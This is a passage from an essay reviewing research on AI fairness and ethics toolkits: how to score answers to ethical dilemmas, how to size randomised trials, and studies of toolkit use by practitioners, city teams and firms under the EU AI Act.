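People can reasonably disagree about a dilemma, so researchers can't mark one answer as correct, but they can score how well someone argues for their answer. In the earlier lending example, the lender had to accept 30 more defaults to approve 7.5 more people in one group who would repay.

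One team might keep the model because those 30 defaults would damage the borrowers' credit as well as the lender's finances. Another might change it because good borrowers shouldn't pay for the defaults of others in their group. A third might write only that fairness comes first, so it chose the fairest model. Raters could give one point for each of the following:

- The team states who loses what under each option.
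- It uses the numbers correctly.
- It gives a reason for accepting one loss to avoid the other.
- It answers the best objection from the people who lose.
- It says what evidence would change its mind.

The first two teams could each earn five points despite choosing opposite options. The third would earn none because it doesn't say which definition of fairness it used.

Raters shouldn't know which teams used the tool, and at least two should score some of the same answers to check that they agree. Cimino and colleagues had two raters score the same 5% of their concept maps, and the raters scored others separately only after reaching good agreement. The raters judged how complete each map was against one drawn up by the research team and an ethics consultant. A model answer like this would be risky for a dilemma, because participants could gain points for sharing the researchers' values.

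Agreement between raters doesn't rule out this bias, because two people from the same department may share it. The researchers could test for it by writing pairs of equally careful answers with opposite conclusions and checking whether both get the same score. They could also recruit raters who are likely to disagree, such as a bank's risk manager and a consumer advocate.

People can learn what raters look for in this kind of scoring, and a language model can write a five-point answer in seconds, so participants would have to answer under supervision or defend their reasons in conversation. Scoring the argument alone also makes no sense when the action being defended is plainly wrong, since a well-written case for giving rejected applicants false explanations deserves no points.

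### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a card game helps practitioners notice problems in data. They prepare a loan dataset that leaves out every applicant an earlier model rejected. They expect 40% of practitioners to mention the omission without the game and want to be able to detect a rise to 60%.

The researchers make two further choices. They use a two-sided 5% test, so if the game has no effect, they will wrongly report one only 5% of the time. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. If people take part individually, the number needed in each group, n, is:

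n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)²

The 0.5 is the average of the two rates. The first term in the brackets is 1.386 and the second is 0.582. The square of their sum is 3.87, and dividing that by 0.04 gives 96.8, so each group needs 97 people.

With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 points only 5% of the time. If the true gap is 20 points, the researchers will see a gap larger than 14 points about 80% of the time. With 12 people in each group, the size of an average workshop, the observed gap would have to be about 40 points to meet the same 5% threshold.

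Card games add a complication because people play them in teams. Teammates hear the same discussion, so five of them provide less information than five people from different teams. An intra-team correlation measures how alike teammates' results are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' to 1 if they are identical. For teams of five and a correlation of 0.2, the researchers multiply the sample by:

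1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

Each group then needs 97 × 1.8 = 174.6, or 175 people, which makes 35 teams. The whole trial needs 350 people, or 1,050 hours of practitioners' time if each person spends three hours on it. Smaller effects require far more people to detect. For a rise from 40% to 50%, each group would need 388 × 1.8, or about 700 people in 140 teams.

Besides making the trial large enough, the researchers should assign whole teams at random and give the comparison teams an equally long session on ordinary model testing. Otherwise, any benefit might come from an hour of discussing data with colleagues. A month later, each participant would review the loan dataset alone, knowing that it was part of a study but not what the researchers had planted in it.

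Everyone should also review a second dataset without a planted problem. A game that only made people complain more would raise the number who mentioned the missing applicants, but it would also produce more false alarms on the second dataset. The researchers should publish their main outcome and analysis before they start. If they tested 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, they would expect one to look like a success even if the game did nothing.

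### The case for close observation

Some objections to such trials are strong. Berman and colleagues favour more tests of effectiveness but acknowledge that experiments usually assume a tool will stay the same. Software changes with each release, and teams change how they work, so a two-year trial may produce a reliable result about a version nobody uses any more.

People also disagree about what these tools should achieve, so whoever chooses the outcome to measure decides what counts as success. If the outcome is the approval gap in the finished model, a card game that persuades a team not to build the model can't be scored. Education researchers have had a similar argument about standard learning outcomes, which critics say can end up measuring how well students take tests. Berman and colleagues suggest that people affected by a system should help decide what an effective tool would achieve.

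Close qualitative study can also reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to count. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues describe a study by Agathe Balayn and others in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. This would have looked like a success in a trial that counted how many metrics people computed. Deng and colleagues call for longer fieldwork inside companies, though researchers often struggle to get access.

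These objections justify studying a tool closely before running a trial, but trials are still needed. Researchers can test a feature that stays the same between versions, such as having each team write down who is missing from its data. People with different values can agree that a dataset leaves out rejected applicants, even if they disagree about what to do next. Education researchers run experiments in schools, which also change constantly, and the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse reviews the quality of such studies.

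Fieldwork has a weakness too, because observers can't see what would have happened without the tool. If a team plays a card game and then fixes a biased model, it might have fixed the model anyway. So the best method depends on what a researcher wants to claim.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | What practitioners believe, want and remember | What they do when nobody asks, and how common their views are |
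| Surveys | How common a view is, if the sample is representative | Whether a tool caused it |
| Watching people use a tool | Where they get stuck or misread the results | Whether the tool helps over a whole project |
| Tests before and after a session | Whether scores changed | Whether they would have changed without the tool |
| Randomised trials | Whether the tool changed the chosen outcome in that setting | Why it did, and whether it would elsewhere |
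| Long fieldwork in a company | How deadlines, managers and colleagues affect a tool's use | What would have happened without the tool |

A company could combine some of these strengths by giving a tool to some teams before others. Suppose teams with a new fairness checklist go from raising two concerns per design review to five, while teams still waiting for the checklist go from two to four, perhaps because of a scandal in the news. The first group's increase is larger by one, which suggests that the checklist added one concern per review.

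This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Randomly choosing which teams start first makes that assumption more plausible. A researcher could also sit in on some reviews to see whether the extra concern was serious and whether anyone acted on it.

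## What happens to the tools inside organisations?

A practitioner who notices a biased model still needs time to fix it, and often a manager's permission. Many researchers therefore argue that better reasoning changes little while deadlines, incentives and authority stay the same. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues supports this claim. More than 120 of its 161 studies mention that companies prioritise other AI development over "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and product schedules that leave time only for a superficial check for bias. Some met resistance from their leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have even less capacity for this work.

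These are mostly practitioners' own accounts, and people may find it easier to blame a deadline than their own lack of skill. More than 120 of the studies also report that practitioners lack knowledge or training, so about 80 or more must report both problems. Several surveys in the review rank lack of knowledge as the top obstacle. A team with a generous schedule could still choose the wrong fairness metric. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how the same tool is used in companies with different deadlines, but such experiments are rare.

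### The workplace that toolkit makers imagine

Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined 27 ethics toolkits to see what their makers expected users to do. They searched in mid-2021 as a practitioner might, mainly on Google, and found 57 candidates. They dropped those that gave no practical guidance, suited only classrooms or showed little sign of use. Technology companies were involved in making 16 of the remaining 27, which included AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool.

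Most of the toolkits were for technical staff. Six named developers as their audience, six named data scientists and five named designers, but only two named managers and one named executives. Several described fairness as both a social and a technical problem, though the work they supported was mainly running code on models. Many advised teams to consult the people a system affects but gave little guidance on how to find them or what to do if those people disagree with the company. One recommended "power-aware" engagement without explaining how to deal with differences in power.

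Each toolkit is also based on an idea of how using it will change a product. In many of them, an individual is meant to reflect on a problem and then change the design. Deon, a program that adds an ethics checklist to a data project, is based on the assumption that developers can influence how their team works. In other toolkits, the team is meant to talk until it agrees. A few rely on outside pressure. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, for example, gives community groups questions to ask officials and software vendors.

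Reflection and team discussion don't address what to do when someone with more authority refuses. In the earlier lending example, a toolkit could help a data scientist calculate how many more defaults a fairer model would cause. But Wong and colleagues found hardly any guidance in the 27 toolkits on whom to persuade, or on what to do if persuasion fails. The design company IDEO's ethics cards state that anyone on a team should feel able to raise a "Pause flag", but this is little help if their manager ignores it. Only the Design Ethically toolkit offered resources for organising with colleagues.

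Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits help people work out who can approve or block a change, and that they support collective action, for example through unions. They are wary of the easier strategy of presenting ethics as a way to reduce business risk. This can win funding, but the funding may shrink if the risk falls, as it could at American lenders now that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has dropped disparate impact.

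The analysis covers what toolkit makers wrote, so it can't show how people used the toolkits. A helpful manager could supply much of what the toolkits lack. Some of the material has changed since 2021, and Fairlearn's user guide now discusses which parts of its social setting a model leaves out.

### A city team and its ethics owner

*Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an employer does provide support. It follows a technical team working for a large, unnamed European city. The city had published a manifesto on responsible data use about five years earlier, and its own ethics experts had built a toolkit to go with it. In autumn 2023 Sonja Rattay spent five weeks with two teams, and she joined meetings online for three months before and after the visit. She interviewed staff 13 times and attended 45 meetings. The paper concentrates on the team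 that kept using the toolkit, so it describes a favourable case.

The toolkit is a workshop built around a poster the size of a tablecloth. A team first writes down what its project is for and whom it serves, then connects the project to the manifesto's values. Next, it scores itself on each value and lists the risks that come with low scores. It then chooses ways to reduce those risks and writes a short brief, which it can cut off the poster and hang up by its desks. An ethics expert runs the first workshop. After that, the team runs its own, led by a member known as the "ethics owner". In this team, that was a data scientist called Nadine in the paper.

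Nadine's main job was to turn workshop ideas into ordinary tasks. The team planned its work in three-week blocks and considered only what was on a shared list, so an idea that stayed on the workshop poster would never get done. For one project, a route planner for people with limited mobility, the workshop had produced the idea of designing for a second imagined user with more complicated needs. Nadine put this on the list and added that a designer should take part, because she worried that someone would forget. Her colleagues reviewed each other's work and pointed out incomplete tasks.

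So the workshops changed what the team planned to build, but some of the problems they raised were beyond the team's control. The team had trained a model to measure how much of a pavement was free for wheelchairs, then realised it could also find badly parked bicycles and misplaced flower pots. The city could use it to fine people without making any more room for wheelchairs. The team tried to guard against this, but it also wanted to share its algorithms, and it couldn't control what others would do with them. Nadine worried that even the route planner might do harm by easing the pressure on other departments to repair the streets. When senior managers wanted an internal version of ChatGPT, the team kept asking who it was for and why the city needed it.

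The team's project manager expected that a manager would have to approve such choices. Team members had learned to see more problems without gaining the authority to solve them. Rattay and colleagues describe the result as moral stress, the anxiety of doubting whether you can meet your moral obligations. Nadine disliked her title because it felt heavy, and several members assumed they were using the toolkit wrongly.

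Rattay and colleagues argue that this discomfort is a normal effect of noticing more. But research on moral stress has found that people often cope by narrowing what they feel responsible for, which can defeat the toolkit's purpose. Rattay and colleagues recommend debriefing sessions and want the rest of the organisation to share the burden instead of leaving it to one small team.

The study covered a single team with unusually supportive colleagues and examined feelings more closely than results. It can't show whether the route planner served people better, or how much of the stress came from the toolkit and how much from the sudden demand for AI after ChatGPT. It does refine the opening claim, because better reasoning changed the tasks the team controlled but had much less effect on decisions made above it.

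### Why developers use the same toolkit differently

Organisations explain only part of how people use a tool. For *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten had no practical experience of fairness metrics, so after this task they took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and then worked on a second model, which predicted people's use of medical services.

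Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not think about fairness on their own. Afterwards they discussed unfair predictions, compared fairness metrics and weighed them against accuracy. The researchers saw no sign that the toolkits affected how people thought about questions of harm beyond a model's predictions, such as whether the hospital should use a model at all.

Twelve of the 30 people used the toolkits uncritically, running every metric and approving the model if some of the numbers looked good. They included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the eleven with the most.

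Whether people used Fairlearn or AIF360 made no notable difference. How they had learned about fairness seemed to matter more. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines considered whether a metric suited the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at all the metrics without thinking about what they meant. People with a background in ethics, sociology or industrial design identified more of the relevant harms. Long experience of machine learning also helped, and three people with no fairness training checked results for separate groups of patients without prompting.

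Training could also mislead. Some participants had learned the popular advice to fix the data first, and concluded that a model's design could not create unfairness.

Participants' accounts of their jobs match the complaints in the 2026 review. Employers often set no requirements about harm, and some people investigated it as volunteers. Participants disagreed about who was responsible, naming developers, managers, the client who requested the model or an ethics committee. The client usually had the final say on whether to use the model. One participant recalled saying in an interview that a company should recommend music worth listening to. The manager called this idealistic and said the company was all about revenue.

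The groups were small, and many of the volunteers had come to learn about harms. The before-and-after comparison is also weak evidence about the toolkits, because newcomers spent the session answering questions about harm, and some credited the conversation more than the software. Still, the study is a good test of whether organisations explain all the differences in how people handle such problems, because participants had no manager to overrule them and no launch date to meet. All 30 worked on the same invented hospital's problem, yet they handled it very differently. More time and authority would probably not have helped the twelve who trusted every number, unless they had used the time to learn what the numbers meant.

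### Do companies use ethics toolkits?

Researchers also disagree about whether the tools reach companies at all. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues wrote that industry uses such resources "rarely, if ever" in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) and "seldom" in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025). They blamed cumbersome software, poor promotion and academics who design toolkits without industry.

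By contrast, Deng and colleagues conclude that many participants in studies from before 2022 had never heard of the toolkits researchers showed them. In studies since 2023, many participants were already using fairness software, checklists and dataset documentation, and adapting them to their own work.

| | Hollanek and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A few works published from 2021 to 2024 | 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025 |
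| What counts as a tool | Any document, product or website meant to change how people design, use or govern AI | Internal policies, outside regulation, guidelines, documentation and software |
| Whom the evidence covers | Practitioners in a few studies, plus reviews of the toolkits themselves | Mostly Western practitioners who agreed to take part in research |
| Possible interest | They were introducing a new toolkit | Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research |

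The disagreement is partly about dates, since most of the evidence for low use predates the rise that the review describes. Some of that evidence also doesn't support the claim well. Hollanek and colleagues, for example, cite a study by Wong and colleagues, who deliberately chose toolkits that showed signs of use and call such toolkits "widely used".

The answer also depends on what is counted. Suppose there are 100 published toolkits, and most large companies use one of the same five. Most toolkits would then go unused even though most large companies use one. The review also counts companies' internal policies, which could become more common even if nobody used a published toolkit.

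The review gives no figure for the share of companies or practitioners who use any tool. As companies created specialist jobs in responsible AI, researchers may have interviewed more specialists, which would make tools look more common even if other developers' habits hadn't changed. One study avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, but it found that they saw AI ethics being taken more seriously, which doesn't show that they used any tools. The review also gives the share of its studies that included Americans as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

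Microsoft employees wrote the review, and the company benefits if such tools seem popular because it started Fairlearn and publishes others like it. The review is hardly promotional, though, since it describes misuse and box-ticking at length and its second author, Agathe Balayn, led the study of the 30 practitioners. Hollanek and colleagues had an interest in the opposite finding, because a shortage of usable toolkits is a good reason to build another.

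The review better reflects current practice because its evidence is newer and much broader. Use of the tools has probably grown from a low level, mostly in larger companies. A survey could measure this more reliably by sampling developers at random and asking each to show the last result they got from such a tool.

### When reflection becomes proof

Law is one likely reason for the growth. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, to manage risks, govern their data and monitor the systems after release. Hollanek's team built the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit, or HEAT, to help providers meet these requirements. British academics and an Italian AI company developed it over more than a year, with advice from a board of outside experts.

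HEAT is a free website with seven areas, ranging from the team's make-up and purpose to what happens after release. Each area contains tasks that explain what to do, why it matters and where the requirement appears in the Act. Most tasks include a form, and the team can download its answers as a single document for compliance reports or future audits.

The makers tried to keep HEAT from becoming a box-ticking exercise. They used colours instead of tick marks to show progress, so that no task would look permanently finished. In the first area, the team has to justify using AI at all, and dropping the idea is a real option. Other tasks cover environmental damage and consulting affected people, neither of which the Act makes mandatory. But when 74 people tried HEAT in August and September 2024, several wanted to know whether completing every task would make them fully compliant. The makers added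 an introduction explaining what to expect.

That question points to a change in the tool's purpose. A team benefits from writing down its doubts in a workshop, but the same doubts could become evidence against the company in a compliance file. The breast-screening team from the earlier example might write on a poster that it can't tell how well its model works for transgender patients. If a regulator might read that sentence, a lawyer could prefer "we assessed performance across relevant groups", which is vaguer and safer but no longer tells the next engineer what to fix. HEAT also separates legal requirements from optional parts, which is honest and useful, but a team short of time will probably skip the optional parts.

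Legal duties also help, because they give companies a reason to fund ethics work. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often cite regulation to win support from their leaders, and that companies start hiring and writing policies before new rules take effect. But a company may adopt procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing what it does, which the reviewers call symbolic compliance. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by adding personnel procedures. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of good conduct even where the employers' practices had not changed.

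The reviewers suspect that something similar is starting to happen with AI. They recommend rules that make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they addressed each risk they found. Companies could record this in HEAT's forms. But HEAT's user tests examined whether people could navigate the site and fit it into their work, not whether anyone built a better system, and its makers still planned to test it on real projects.

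The Act's timetable affects how strong this pressure is. Under the law as adopted, most of the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should therefore check which dates are in force before planning around them.

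HEAT's future depends on demand for help with legal compliance. During the project, a global consulting firm bought the Italian company. The firm keeps the main version free and plans to pay for upkeep by offering its clients customised private copies. Those clients will presumably care most about the parts that help them comply with the law.

### Can a record help a junior colleague object?

Toolkit makers can reply that procedures and records give people standing they would otherwise lack, as participants in Madaio and colleagues' checklist study hoped. Other studies give this some support.

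The ethics expert who ran the city's workshops told Rattay that people often have a small, nagging doubt but no meeting in which to raise it. The workshop provided that meeting, and the team then saw each idea on Nadine's task list whenever it planned new work. In Balayn's study, one experienced practitioner used a toolkit's results to explain fairness to business colleagues who couldn't read code. The 2026 review found that some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, so that time spent on it doesn't look wasted.

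Recording an objection gets it heard, but its effect depends on who reviews the record. Suppose a junior analyst at the lender writes in the project file that the model wrongly refuses too many good borrowers in one group. If the file goes to a committee that can stop the release, the manager has to answer the point. If only the manager signs the file, it may just record that the analyst was overruled. A useful form would therefore name the person who must reply and someone else the analyst can appeal to. According to Deng and colleagues, review boards that could hear such appeals remain rare and often lack clear authority. Some of the studies they reviewed suggest that staff also need a safe way to take concerns outside the company.

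None of these studies counted how often junior staff objected with and without a record, or how often they succeeded. The closest comparison is still the nurses who felt more able to speak up after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, but they worked in a different field. The best example from software is Eli, a junior analyst on the city team. After the pavement project she began to notice bicycles blocking the way for wheelchairs, and in a workshop she asked how to get officials to act. The team added a task to share its obstacle data with the officials. Her colleagues already agreed with her, though, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a junior employee objects to something a manager wants.
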